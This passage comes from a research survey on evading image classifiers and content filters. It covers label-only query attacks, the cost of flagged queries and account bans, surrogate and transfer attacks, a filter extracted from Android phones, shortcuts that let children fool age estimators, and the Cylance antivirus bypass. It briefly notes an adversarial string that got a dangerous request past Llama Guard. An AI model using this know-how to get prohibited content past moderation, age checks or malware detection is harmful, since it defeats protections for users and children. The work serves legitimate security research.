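3. It steps along this estimated normal into the allowed region, from where the line back to the original should meet the boundary at a closer point.

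The average in the second operation resembles the NES estimate, except that a plus or minus one replaces the measured slope. In the two-input example, NES used the directions (1.2, −0.5) and (0.8, 0.6). Both raise the score, so at the boundary the system would block both shifted copies, and the estimated normal would be the average of (−1.2, 0.5) and (−0.8, −0.6), which is (−1.0, −0.05). The second sign is wrong, because raising the second input lowers the score. NES got both signs right from these directions because it gave the steeper one more weight. HopSkipJump needs more samples to compensate. A third direction, (0.3, 1.5), lowers the score and passes, and the average becomes (−0.57, 0.47), with both signs correct.

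Salmani and colleagues point out that about half of the shifted copies are blocked, so the method draws many penalties from a service that punishes flagged queries.

Sign-OPT (2020) works directly on g. Estimating the slope of g by finite differences would require a fresh binary search for every trial direction, but it takes only one query to find out whether g rises or falls. Suppose g(v) is 0.30. The attacker tilts v slightly towards a random direction n and submits the picture at distance 0.30 along the tilted line. If it passes, the boundary is closer that way. If not, it is farther. He repeats this for about 200 random tilts and combines the answers as

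∇g(v) ≈ Σ sgn[g(v + τnᵢ) − g(v)] · nᵢ,

where τ is the small size of each tilt. He then moves v the opposite way, towards smaller distances. Each estimate costs about 200 queries, compared with at least 2,000 if he measured every distance by binary search.

### Flipping signs in blocks

RayS (2020) uses only directions in which every entry is +1 or −1, rather than continuous ones. This suits an L-infinity limit, because successful perturbations often change nearly every input by the maximum allowed, as they do in Square Attack. For each input, the attacker chooses only whether to raise or lower it, not how much to change it relative to the others.

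A standard colour picture still has 2 to the power of 150,528 such directions. RayS starts with every entry at +1, divides the list of inputs into two equal blocks and flips the signs in one block at a time. If a flip shortens the distance to the boundary, RayS keeps it. It then divides the list into four blocks, then eight, and so on, and stops once the distance falls within the permitted perturbation size. After ten levels it has 1,024 blocks of 147 inputs each and has tested 2,046 flips.

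On the two-input picture, the starting direction (+1, +1) never reaches the boundary. Flipping the first sign gives (−1, +1), which reaches it at a distance of 0.025. Flipping the second sign as well gives (−1, −1) and increases the distance to 0.05, so RayS undoes that flip.

Most of the queries go into the binary searches that measure the candidates. ADBA (2025), short for approximation decision boundary approach, avoids many of these queries because it only needs to determine which of two candidates is closer. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately to get two candidate directions, then tries both at the current best distance. If neither passes, ADBA keeps the old direction. If one passes, it switches to that one. If both pass, it shortens the distance in steps until only one still passes or it reaches a step limit, such as eight.

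Suppose the best distance so far is 0.40 and the two candidates have boundaries at 0.21 and 0.34. Both pass at 0.40, but only the first passes at 0.30. These four queries are enough to choose the first candidate and reduce the best distance to 0.30, whereas two full binary searches would have taken 20. The first candidate's exact boundary is still unknown, but ADBA can reduce the distance further in later rounds.

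### Why random guessing fails

Blocks of signs may look like a mere convenience. Liu and colleagues show why an attacker needs something of the kind. Imagine that he draws directions of random +1 and −1 entries until one has a cosine of at least ζ with the true gradient. Their first theorem says that he will succeed with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of draws m satisfies

m ≥ ln(1/δ) · e^(C·d·ζ²),

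where d is the number of inputs and C is a constant of at least 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. For an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1, with C = 1, the formula gives 0.693 × e^30.72, or about 1.5 × 10^13 draws. And a cosine of 0.1 is a modest target. With weights of equal size, it means getting 55% of the signs right.

That many draws would be enough, but far fewer should do. The proof supports an exponent half as large, which would give about 3.2 million draws at C = 1. Treating the cosine as normally distributed, which is reasonable if the gradient is spread over many inputs, gives about 46 million. But every draw uses at least one query, and CIFAR-10 images are tiny. For an image with 150,528 inputs, the same approximation gives a number of draws with more than 300 digits.

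The working attacks avoid this problem by using the results of many queries instead of relying on one lucky draw. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT combine many answers that each give a little information. RayS and ADBA keep partial improvements, and they also work on blocks of pixels, which helps because neighbouring pixels often need the same sign. If the gradient were constant within each of 1,024 equal blocks, choosing one random sign per block would typically give a cosine of magnitude 1/32 instead of 1/388. Real gradients are much less regular, so the gain is smaller.

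A second theorem concerns the block search in RayS. It says that the agreement between the final direction and the signs of the gradient is at least

(‖∇L‖₁ / G_max) · (1 − ϖ),

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the gradient's entries, G_max is an upper limit on any single entry, and ϖ adds up the losses from choosing a block that was not the best at its level. With small losses, RayS approaches the direction of the fast gradient sign method without any access to the gradient. The theorem assumes that these losses are small and doesn't prove it, so it is more useful as a guide to what an attacker should improve.

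### A start from the picture's own frequencies

Liu and colleagues based their attack, DPAttack, on this analysis. Most earlier attacks started from random noise, another photograph or a direction whose components all had the same sign, and their designers focused on the search that followed.

DPAttack computes its starting direction from the picture itself, without querying the system. It divides the picture into small squares and expresses each as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine stripes, as JPEG compression does. It then measures how much the strength of each pattern varies across the picture, generates random noise with the same mix of patterns, and keeps only the sign of the noise at each pixel value.

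The reasoning behind this start comes from a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which the researchers added noise to one pattern at a time. Networks reacted more to noise in broad patterns than in fine ones, and broad patterns also vary more in ordinary photographs. For a vision transformer, the correlation between how strongly the network reacted to a pattern and how much that pattern varies in photographs was 0.81 to 0.93 across the brightness channel and the two colour channels. For ResNet-50, the network in their main test, it was above 0.9 for colour but only 0.03 for brightness, the channel to which networks are most sensitive. The reasoning therefore can't fully explain why the start works on ResNet-50.

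The starting direction did work on ResNet-50, where it reached the decision boundary at an average L-infinity distance of 0.078, compared with 0.315 to 0.518 for five other starts, including those of RayS and ADBA. A third theorem states that the start agrees with the gradient's signs better than chance on average if the noise correlates with a stand-in for the gradient and the stand-in is close enough to the real gradient. The theorem therefore assumes most of what a sceptic would want proved.

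The claim that the attack starts without queries also needs qualifying, because the best size for the squares depends on the network. Testing several sizes on each picture takes about 15 queries, or 25 on a network trained to resist perturbations. Liu and colleagues also report a version with a fixed size, but they picked the size that had performed best, which a real attacker could do only after some practice on the target.

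### Keeping the pattern intact

DPAttack then searches much as ADBA does, but it never splits a run of neighbouring inputs that have the same sign in the starting direction. Equal blocks would cut across these runs. Suppose a block of 100 inputs has the wrong sign on the first 60 and the right sign on the other 40. Flipping the whole block corrects 60 signs and spoils 40, a net gain of 20, whereas flipping only the first 60 gains all 60. DPAttack combines the runs into groups and flips large groups before small ones. On ImageNet, treating each run as a unit reduces about 150,000 inputs to roughly 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 units, depending on the size of the squares. The attack also stores a candidate that passed when its partner failed and compares it with later ones.

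By the fourth theorem, this search's expected agreement with the gradient's signs is at least as high as equal splitting's after any number of queries. The fifth theorem covers gradients made up of blocks of constant sign. To recover a block of |B| inputs, equal splitting needs on the order of log₂(d/|B|) queries, while the pattern search needs a number proportional to the count of runs that touch the block. For single-input blocks, the figure for equal splitting is about 17, and the researchers measured the figure for the pattern search at close to 1.

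This result is hard to apply because, in the convolutional networks tested, the largest 2% of gradient entries changed sign at almost every input. A run several inputs long would therefore contain inputs that need opposite signs, and a search that never splits runs can't correct them separately. Such a search can't recover the whole gradient, but an attack can succeed with only some of the signs right.

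Experiments that swap one component at a time are more convincing than the theorems. Within 500 queries, ADBA's own combination of a uniform start and equal splitting fooled a vision transformer on 75.5% of images. Using the new start raised this to 77.0%, and also replacing equal splitting with the pattern search raised it to 85.5%. On a network trained to resist perturbations, the three success rates were 45.0%, 37.0% and 50.5%. The new start alone made the attack worse on that network because equal splitting broke up the pattern that made the start useful.

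### Results on ImageNet

The main test used ResNet-50 and 200 images with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, and any wrong label counted as a success. The DPAttack column is for the version that chooses its square size separately for each image.

| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
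| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DPAttack has a large lead when few queries are allowed, but the lead disappears when many are. HopSkipJump hardly improves after 500 queries, perhaps partly because the researchers had tuned its sampling for small numbers of queries. With a limit of 5,000, the median number of queries was 263 for RayS, 102 for ADBA and 39 for DPAttack.

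Hiding its scores seems to give a service little protection. Against the same kind of network at the same perturbation size, Square Attack, which uses scores, needed a mean of 73 queries and a median of 11, while DPAttack, which sees only labels, needed a mean of 180 and a median of 39. The comparison is rough because the test images differed, but an attacker who sees only labels seems to need about two to four times as many queries.

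Hiding scores helps the defender more when the limit is on L2 size. With L2 capped at 5 and up to 5,000 queries, the better version of DPAttack succeeded on 67.5% of images against ResNet-50, and the best of the older label-only attacks succeeded on 61.5%. Square Attack, which sees scores, succeeded on 99.3% at the same L2 limit, though its query budget may have been different. Label-only search is now very efficient at finding small changes spread over a whole picture, but clearly less efficient at keeping the total size of those changes down.

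DPAttack's advantage over ADBA also depends on the target. On a large model that matches pictures to text descriptions, DPAttack had a success rate of 39.5% within 50 queries, compared with 7.5% for ADBA. On an ImageNet network trained to resist perturbations, DPAttack reached 48.5% after 1,000 queries and ADBA 45.0%, a small difference for a test on 200 images. A version of DPAttack with added random noise also evaded Blacklight, a stateful defence.

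### Four commercial services

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labeling services, using random photographs from ImageNet. At an L-infinity limit of 0.05, the success rates and mean query counts were as follows.

| Service | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 53%, 28 queries | 100%, 19 queries |
| Baidu General Image Recognition | 65%, 26 queries | 90%, 20 queries |
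| Tencent DetectLabel Pro | 33%, 26 queries | 75%, 20 queries |
| Imagga | 83%, 105 queries | 100%, 20 queries |

At a limit of 0.1, DPAttack succeeded on at least 97% of pictures on every service, using 16 queries on average. ADBA's success rate ranged from 56% to 99%.

Twenty queries is far fewer than the estimated 20,000 in the 2017 attack on Google Cloud Vision, but that attack had to produce a chosen label, while here any change of the top label was enough. The top label may be easy to change on a service with thousands of overlapping labels. Liu and colleagues don't state the query limit or how many pictures they sent to each service, and their query counts cover only successful attacks, so the figures for the harder services probably understate the effort.

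All four are general labelling services. A nudity filter has only a few categories, and a blocked picture may be much farther from the filter's boundary than a photograph of a dog is from the boundary with the nearest other breed. DPAttack is also less useful to an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer. The researchers note that its starting direction preserves the strength of each wave pattern but not its position, which may limit its ability to steer a picture towards a chosen label.

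## What does the search cost, and can an attacker avoid it?

Nobody at a labelling service objects when a customer sends the same dog twenty times. On a platform that forbids nudity, every blocked upload counts against the account that sent it. For this reason, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total number of queries, by which researchers had ranked label-only attacks, is the wrong measure. They write the cost as

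cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. Suppose the extra cost is 1,000 times the small one. A search with 300 queries, 200 of them flagged, then costs 200,300 units, while a search with 2,000 queries, 50 of them flagged, costs only 52,000.

### How many queries standard attacks get flagged

Debenedetti and colleagues ran the standard attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. ImageNet has no forbidden class, so they counted a query as flagged whenever the network still gave the original label. The table shows the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median perturbation of the stated size. (OPT, from 2018, is the predecessor of Sign-OPT and measures every distance by binary search.)

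| Attack | Perturbation size | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | L2 of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L-infinity of 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |

RayS gets a larger share of its queries flagged than HopSkipJump does, because most of the sign flips it tries don't help and leave the picture blocked. But it needs so few queries that it still gets the fewest flagged in total.

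Score-based searches usually start from the blocked picture and stop at the first version that passes, so nearly all of their queries are flagged. Square Attack needed 73 queries on average against ResNet-50, and about 72 of them would have counted against the attacker's account.

### Approaching the boundary from the allowed side

To reduce the number of flagged queries, Debenedetti and colleagues borrowed from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With only one egg, you have to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. A flagged query is like a broken egg, so the attacker starts from a picture that passes and moves towards the blocked original in small steps until the filter flags a query.

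In the earlier example, the picture passes at distance 1 and the boundary lies at 0.368. Binary search finds the boundary to within 0.001 in ten queries, five of them flagged. Steps of 0.001 from the allowed side take 633 queries, but only the last is flagged. A compromise is to take steps of 0.032 until the filter blocks a picture, go back to the last one that passed, and continue in steps of 0.001. This takes 45 queries, with two flagged.

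The trick works for measuring a distance but not for checking whether a single random shift passes, because the attacker can't know beforehand which shifts the filter will block. HopSkipJump uses 93% of its queries for such checks in L2 attacks, and RayS only 36%. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore had HopSkipJump estimate the boundary's direction with the older OPT method, which measures a distance for every random tilt. They also let RayS stop measuring once a new distance was clearly shorter than the old one.

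The next table compares these variants with the original attacks at the same perturbation sizes.

| Variant | Flagged queries | Queries that pass |
|---|---|---|
| RayS, small steps only | 2.37 times fewer | 3.42 times as many |
| RayS, large then small steps | 1.77 times fewer | 8% fewer |
| OPT, small steps only | 7.25 times fewer | 352 times as many |
| OPT, large then small steps | 4.09 times fewer | 4.62 times as many |
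| HopSkipJump, small steps only | 1.56 times fewer | 1,419 times as many |
| HopSkipJump, large then small steps | 28% more | 30 times as many |

RayS with both step sizes beats the original on both counts, so an attacker under an L-infinity limit loses nothing by using it. Under an L2 limit, the best HopSkipJump variant avoids about 340 flagged queries but sends more than 1.1 million extra pictures that pass, or about 3,300 for each flagged query avoided.

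The predicted saving was much larger. Debenedetti and colleagues derived bounds under which OPT's estimate, combined with small steps, needs d² times fewer flagged queries than Sign-OPT's or HopSkipJump's, where d is the number of inputs. For a standard colour picture, d² is about 23 billion. The bounds ignore constant factors and describe very long searches, so they are a poor guide to an attack that ends after a few hundred flagged queries.

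The researchers also tried RayS on a commercial nudity detector, using 200 ImageNet pictures another nudity classifier had marked as unsafe. The original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median L-infinity size of 32/255, and the careful version needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. These changes were visible, partly because the service accepts only whole brightness steps, which makes small improvements hard to measure. Under the rules Meta published at the time, seven violations brought a one-day ban on posting. An attacker who abandoned each account at that point would use 25 accounts per picture with the original attack and 12 with the careful one.

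### When harmless queries also cost something

Salmani and colleagues object that a million harmless uploads are not free. They take the platform X as their example, with a limit of 2,400 posts a day and suspension after roughly five to ten violations. An ordinary label-only attack, with half its queries flagged, would lose its account after about 20 posts. But an attack that sends a million harmless pictures to save on flagged ones would use up the daily limit of about 400 accounts, while 100 flagged queries would cost only ten. (This assumes that the attacker is in a hurry. With ten accounts, he could send the million pictures in about six weeks.)

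Their framework sets the cost of a passing query at 1 and the cost of a flagged query at a chosen value c, and changes two steps of the existing attacks to keep the total low. The first change is to the search along the line from a passing picture to a blocked one. The new search divides the interval in the ratio 1 to c, rather than in half, and tests a point nearer the passing end. With c = 9, the first test lies a tenth of the way along the line. If that picture passes, the test rules out a tenth of the interval at a cost of 1, and if the filter blocks it, the test rules out the other nine tenths at a cost of 9. At c = 1,000, ordinary binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as this method.

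The second change is to the random shifts that HopSkipJump uses to estimate the boundary's direction. Salmani and colleagues centre the shifts farther inside the allowed region, so that the filter blocks fewer of the shifted copies, and correct for this by giving blocked copies more weight. If 90% of the copies pass, each blocked copy counts nine times as much as each passing one. A larger move avoids more flagged queries but makes each sample less informative. The framework calculates the best compromise for a given c by assuming that the boundary is flat nearby.

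With c at 1,000 and a total budget of 250,000, the two changes cut HopSkipJump's median L2 size from 23.7 to 12.3 on one network and from 22.5 to 10.7 on another. At c = 2 they made little difference, cutting the size on the first network from 2.24 to 2.13. All four attacks that the researchers adapted also beat the careful version of HopSkipJump on ResNet-50, even when the researchers counted only flagged queries. The adapted attacks probably did better because they kept HopSkipJump's more efficient way of estimating direction, which Debenedetti and colleagues had replaced.

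An attacker using the framework has to choose c, and platforms don't publish enough to calculate it. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from Facebook's and Twitter's rules that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a harmless one. The new methods help considerably in that range, but the ratio could be quite different for an attacker who can buy accounts cheaply or doesn't mind waiting.

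### Hours and accounts

A service can also limit how fast anyone sends queries, whatever they contain. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit of 20 queries a minute for the free version of Microsoft's Azure Face and a default of 10 a second for the paid one. A search of 10,000 queries would take 8 hours and 20 minutes at the first rate and just under 17 minutes at the second. The paper also gives limits of about 3 a second for the face-recognition service Face++, where the same search would take about 56 minutes, and 25 to 100 a second for image functions in Amazon Rekognition, where it would take less than seven minutes.

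These limits would hardly stop a patient attacker, although Kaznacheev and colleagues call them tight. An attack that needs only twenty queries, as DPAttack did on several labelling services, can be run within one minute on the free version.

Bans are a bigger obstacle. If the service flags half of the 10,000 queries and bans an account after 50 flags, the search uses up 100 accounts. With a limit of seven flags, it uses up 715. RayS, with its 244 flagged queries, would need five accounts at the limit of 50 and 35 at the limit of seven.

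The two kinds of limit often apply in different places. A company that sells moderation expects its customers to send forbidden pictures, and the detector in the RayS test charged the same for every query. An attacker who searches through his own account with the platform's supplier therefore faces only the rate limit and the bill.

### Searching on a surrogate

The attacker can avoid most of these queries by searching on a surrogate model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to build one using only the target's labels. They started with 100 to 150 pictures of handwritten digits, had the target label them and trained a surrogate on the results. They then made a copy of each picture, shifted slightly in the direction to which the surrogate's output was most sensitive, had the target label the copies and trained again. Each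 round doubles the collection, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. The new pictures help the surrogate learn where the target's decision boundary lies. Surrogates trained on random noise instead failed to learn.

The researchers attacked digit classifiers they had trained through their own accounts at Amazon, Google and MetaMind, a company that offered deep learning online. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the digits altered using surrogates trained on 800 queries, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. For MetaMind, the researchers built one surrogate from digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. A surrogate evidently doesn't have to be good at the task, since after 6,400 queries this one produced changes that fooled the target 78.72% of the time, even though it classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly.

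These rates come from an easy setting. The perturbations had an L-infinity size of 0.3, six times the limit in most of the photograph tests, and the Amazon and Google models already misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the Google service in this test trained a model on the customer's data, whereas Google Cloud Vision is already trained on large amounts of Google's data.

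Debenedetti and colleagues add that training a surrogate for a real filter would also produce flagged queries, since the surrogate needs examples from both sides of the boundary. Suppose that 800 queries were enough, that half of them were flagged, and that each account lasted for seven flagged queries. Training the surrogate would then use up 58 accounts, compared with 12 for a single picture in the careful RayS search. The attacker could reuse the surrogate without further training queries, so by the fifth picture it would have taken fewer accounts than RayS. A nudity filter would probably take far more than 800 queries to imitate, though, because Papernot and colleagues found that larger inputs and more complex models raise the number.

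Some attackers skip the training queries and rely on transfer from models trained on public data. In 2016, according to Ilyas and colleagues, a group led by Yanpei Liu computed perturbations on several ImageNet networks at once and sent the resulting pictures to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. Only 18% of the pictures transferred, but each had to produce a particular wrong label, so the figure probably understates how often a blocked picture would get past a filter.

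Even an 18% success rate could be enough for someone who has many pictures and doesn't care which ones get through. Out of 100 uploads, 18 would appear online and 82 would be flagged. If each account lasts for seven flagged uploads, the attacker would use up 12 accounts, which is less than one per successful picture.

### When the surrogate doesn't match

Most laboratory tests of transfer use a surrogate and a target trained on the same data, which makes transfer easier. Marco Alecci, who later led the audit of commercial moderation services, noticed this problem when he and his colleagues tried to attack large companies' models and didn't know what data to train a surrogate on. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tested mismatches between the surrogate and the target in data source, model architecture and the balance between the two classes.

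They collected pictures for three tasks (bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women), once from Bing and once from Google. For each task they trained 24 models, covering both sources, three architectures and four class balances from 50/50 to 20/80. They then used seven attacks to make adversarial examples on every model and tried them on all 24. They also tried six simple edits, such as blurring the picture or adding a black square, which brought the total to 12,960 tests.

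Architecture had the largest effect on transfer. The attacks transferred much better between models with the same architecture, and most nearly failed when the architectures differed. The best attack, a variant of the fast gradient sign method built for transfer, succeeded nearly 100% of the time in four of the eight combinations of match and mismatch on the men-or-women task. Transfer was weakest on the bicycle-or-motorbike task, where the models' accuracy was almost perfect. In 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task, a simple edit did better than a computed perturbation, mostly where the architectures differed.

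Papernot and colleagues had found that the surrogate's architecture made little difference. But they trained their surrogates on the target's answers, while Alecci and colleagues trained each model separately. Copying the target's answers may make up for a poor guess about its architecture, which would give the attacker a good reason to use some queries this way.

Class imbalance in the target's training data made attacks easier in one direction and harder in the other. When the target was trained on four pictures of one class for every one of the other, it was easy to disguise examples of the rare class as the common one and very hard to do the reverse. Forbidden content is often the rare class in a filter's training data, so this asymmetry would usually favour the attacker.

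There is less evidence on data sources. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing models on Google models with attacks in the opposite direction and found some difference. This shows that the choice of source can matter, but not how much an attacker loses by having the wrong data. The tests also allowed large changes, up to 0.3 in L-infinity norm, so barely visible changes could well transfer worse.

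*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to models trained to resist perturbations, with more than 130,000 evaluations. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applied it to detectors of faked images, keeping classes balanced and varying only data and architecture.

### Taking the model off the phone

An attacker who has the target model itself avoids all of these mismatches, and if a filter runs on his phone, he already has a copy. Since late 2024, Google has installed SafetyCore on most Android phones, where it detects and blurs sensitive images without sending them to a server. According to the French technology site Clubic, the start-up Skyld extracted the model from Android and used its parameters to fool it into passing slightly altered explicit pictures and blurring pictures of a puppy, an aeroplane at sunset and a man in a jumper. Google puts the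 same model on every device, so Skyld says the attack would work on hundreds of millions of phones.

An attacker who extracts the model has white-box access and can test as many versions as he likes without the filter's operator seeing. White-box attacks have worked on ordinary image networks since 2013, so Skyld's claim is plausible. But the account in Clubic comes from the company and doesn't give a success rate for SafetyCore, the perturbation sizes or the number of pictures tested. Skyld also sells protection for model parameters, one of the remedies its founder, Marie Paindavoine, recommends. She says the company warned Google before publishing, and the article includes no reply from Google.

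Skyld also reports getting a dangerous request past Llama Guard, Meta's filter for conversations with language models, by adding a short computed string of characters. Attackers don't need to extract that model, because Meta publishes its parameters.

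## How do errors in training data help an attacker?

An attacker can use query searches, surrogates and extracted models to find out what a trained filter misjudges. If he knows something about the filter's training data, he can sometimes skip that work, because a filter learns the mistakes and coincidences in its examples along with the useful patterns. The errors may already be in the data, or he may plant them himself.

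A handful of training examples can strongly affect a simple text filter. A naive Bayes filter counts how many safe and how many abusive training posts contain each token (a word or other piece of text), and it treats each token in a new post as separate evidence. Suppose it has learned from 10,000 posts of each kind, and one token, perhaps an unusual place name, appears in only 12 of them, all labeled "safe". The filter adds one to each count to avoid zeros, a step known as add-one smoothing. It then estimates the token's frequency as 13/10,002 among safe posts and 1/10,002 among abusive ones, so it multiplies the odds of "safe" by 13 for any post that contains the token.

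If the filter gives an abusive post odds of 1 to 20 of being safe (about 5%), adding the token raises them to 13 to 20 (39%). A second token with the same history raises the probability to 89%. The arithmetic is the same whether the 12 posts really were safe, a moderator mislabelled them, or an attacker wrote them.

### Wrong labels

Suppose the token is a new insult and all 12 posts were abusive, but moderators who didn't know the word marked them safe. The filter then multiplies the odds of "safe" by 13 when a post contains the word, instead of dividing them by 13 as it would with correct labels. The 12 errors make up 0.06% of the training data and change the odds by a factor of 169. The same number of errors would have much less effect on a common insult. If a word appears in 1,200 abusive posts and moderators mislabel 12 of them, the filter still divides the odds of "safe" by about 91.

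Labelling mistakes are common even in widely used research data. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong in the test sets of ten popular collections of images, text and audio. For each collection, they had a model predict the labels of examples it had not trained on, and flagged those where the prediction and the given label disagreed most. Five crowdworkers then checked each flagged example, or a random sample of them for the two largest collections. The researchers counted an error when fewer than three of the five agreed with the given label, which happened for about half of the flagged examples. The workers did not check the unflagged examples, so the true error rates are probably higher.

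The label error rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick sketches, with 2.9% for film reviews and 5.8% for ImageNet. Some of the labels counted as errors are matters of opinion. Of the 2,916 in ImageNet, the workers agreed on a different label for 1,428, and in another 597 they saw both the given object and the suggested one.

These are general test sets, so the error rate in a filter's training data could be higher or lower. The errors were mostly systematic, with one kind of thing repeatedly mistaken for a similar one, and this matters more to an attacker than the rate. Neural networks tolerate a lot of random label noise, but they can learn a repeated mistake. On the mislabelled ImageNet pictures, larger networks agreed with the original labels more often than smaller ones did, and with the corrected labels less often. A service that tests its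 filter on data with the same mistakes would therefore have trouble noticing that the filter had learned them.

An attacker still has to find the errors. If the filter's developer used a public collection, the attacker could run the same check on it, because Northcutt and colleagues published their code. However, they studied how wrong labels affect benchmarks and did not test whether anyone could use those labels to get past a filter.

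### Stubble, lipstick and age

A filter can also learn something exploitable from data whose labels are all correct. In the naive Bayes example, the place name may appear only in safe posts because few people have written about the place. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a pattern that goes with a label in the training data but doesn't cause it. In one well-known collection of celebrity photographs, so many of the blond people are women that a network trained to recognise gender uses hair colour instead. People can see these shortcuts, unlike the faint textures that Ilyas and colleagues found, so an attacker may be able to guess them without sending a query.

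In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested whether such guesses work on models that estimate age from a face. They treat make-up as a true shortcut. Facial hair is not one, because growing up causes it. But a child can draw it on, so a model that relies on it is just as easy to fool.

Researchers took photographs of children from three data sets and used software to draw stubble, a moustache, lipstick or eye make-up on each face. They kept the overlays crude to imitate what a child could do with a marker or cosmetics. Seven models then estimated the children's ages. The limit was 13, the minimum age on Facebook and Instagram. The flip rate is the share of children whom a model correctly placed under 13 before the alteration but at 13 or over after it. In a second test, an image generator made the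 same alterations more realistically.

| Alteration | Average flip rate, drawn | Highest for any model and data set, drawn | Average flip rate, generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubble | 20.8% | 61.4% | 36.3% |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 39.5% | 8.8% |
| Eye make-up | 4.8% | 22.4% | 9.8% |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 8.4% | 15.7% |

The alterations affected some models much more than others. Drawn stubble raised estimates from MiVOLO, a specialised age model, by about seven to nine years on average. No alteration flipped more than 7.3% of decisions by LLaVA-1.6, a general model that answers questions about pictures. The effect also varied with the ethnicity of the people photographed. On one data set, stubble flipped 24.0% of decisions for Indian children and 13.9% for East Asian children.

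The drawn moustache made MiVOLO slightly more accurate on all three data sets, which would be surprising if the models had simply learned that facial hair means adulthood. The generated moustaches worked much better as an attack, so perhaps the drawn ones didn't look enough like hair. But drawn stubble also flipped slightly more decisions for girls than for boys. None of the overlays was a neutral smudge of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the resemblance to a beard and how much from a dark, rough chin.

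The researchers then tried a repair that left each model unchanged. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal features, using ordinary faces and a few altered pictures of children. When the altered pictures equalled 1% of the under-age examples, ordinary training left MiVOLO with a flip rate of about 34% when stubble was added. The best of the other methods, which sorts the training pictures into clusters and adjusts how much each cluster counts, reduced the rate to 3.7%.

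That is a large improvement, but the test was easy. It used the same four overlays as the training data, so it doesn't show how well the repaired models would handle a new disguise. It also included only children. Since the training data contained altered children but no altered adults, the classifier may have learned a new shortcut, that drawn stubble means a child. A classifier using that shortcut would score perfectly on this test but might turn away adults with real stubble.

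Sarridis and colleagues altered photographs rather than painting faces, and a real service may combine the age estimate with other signals, such as account activity. Still, children have evidently thought of drawing on facial hair, which was among the workarounds found in a UK survey reported in Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE*.

### An antivirus program with a favourite game

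In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber used a learned bias to get malware past antivirus software from Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry. The software used a neural network to score files from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the firm's researchers reverse-engineered the software on their own computers, where they could score any file as often as they liked. This gave them something close to white-box access, as with the filter taken from Android phones.

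The network used 7,000 features of each file, many of which depended only on the file's text. The software also had a short list of known programs, including a popular online game, and this list could override the network's classification. The researchers guessed that Cylance had wrongly blocked the game, added it to the list and later retrained the network, which might have left a bias towards text from that game.

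The researchers appended text from the game's program file to a well-known hacking tool, and its score rose from −852 to +999. The tool still ran, because text added to the end of a file doesn't change what the program does. The same method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. In a larger test on 384 malicious files, 88.54% passed when the researchers added the text several times. As with the two tokens in the naive Bayes filter, the added evidence of harmlessness outweighed the evidence of harm, which remained in the file.

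BlackBerry (2019) replied that this was "not a universal bypass", because it got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. Skylight Cyber's account casts some doubt on this, since its researchers ran modified tools on machines protected by Cylance and no other component stopped the tools, but they describe that check only for their early samples. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public security warning from CERT Coordination Center, gives both the reported success rate of about 85% and the 50% that Cylance found in its own tests, and concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

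To repair the product, BlackBerry added checks for tampering to the component that reads files, changed the model to detect when certain features carry too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It released a patch on 21 July, three days after the researchers published. Loeb (2019) reports in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that the researchers had not told Cylance beforehand, so customers were exposed in the meantime.

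The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published text but thought that the remaining features would almost certainly allow similar tricks. In September, Skylight Cyber wrote that the original method still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition. This was a demonstration, though it used real malware on a product in use.

### Planting the errors

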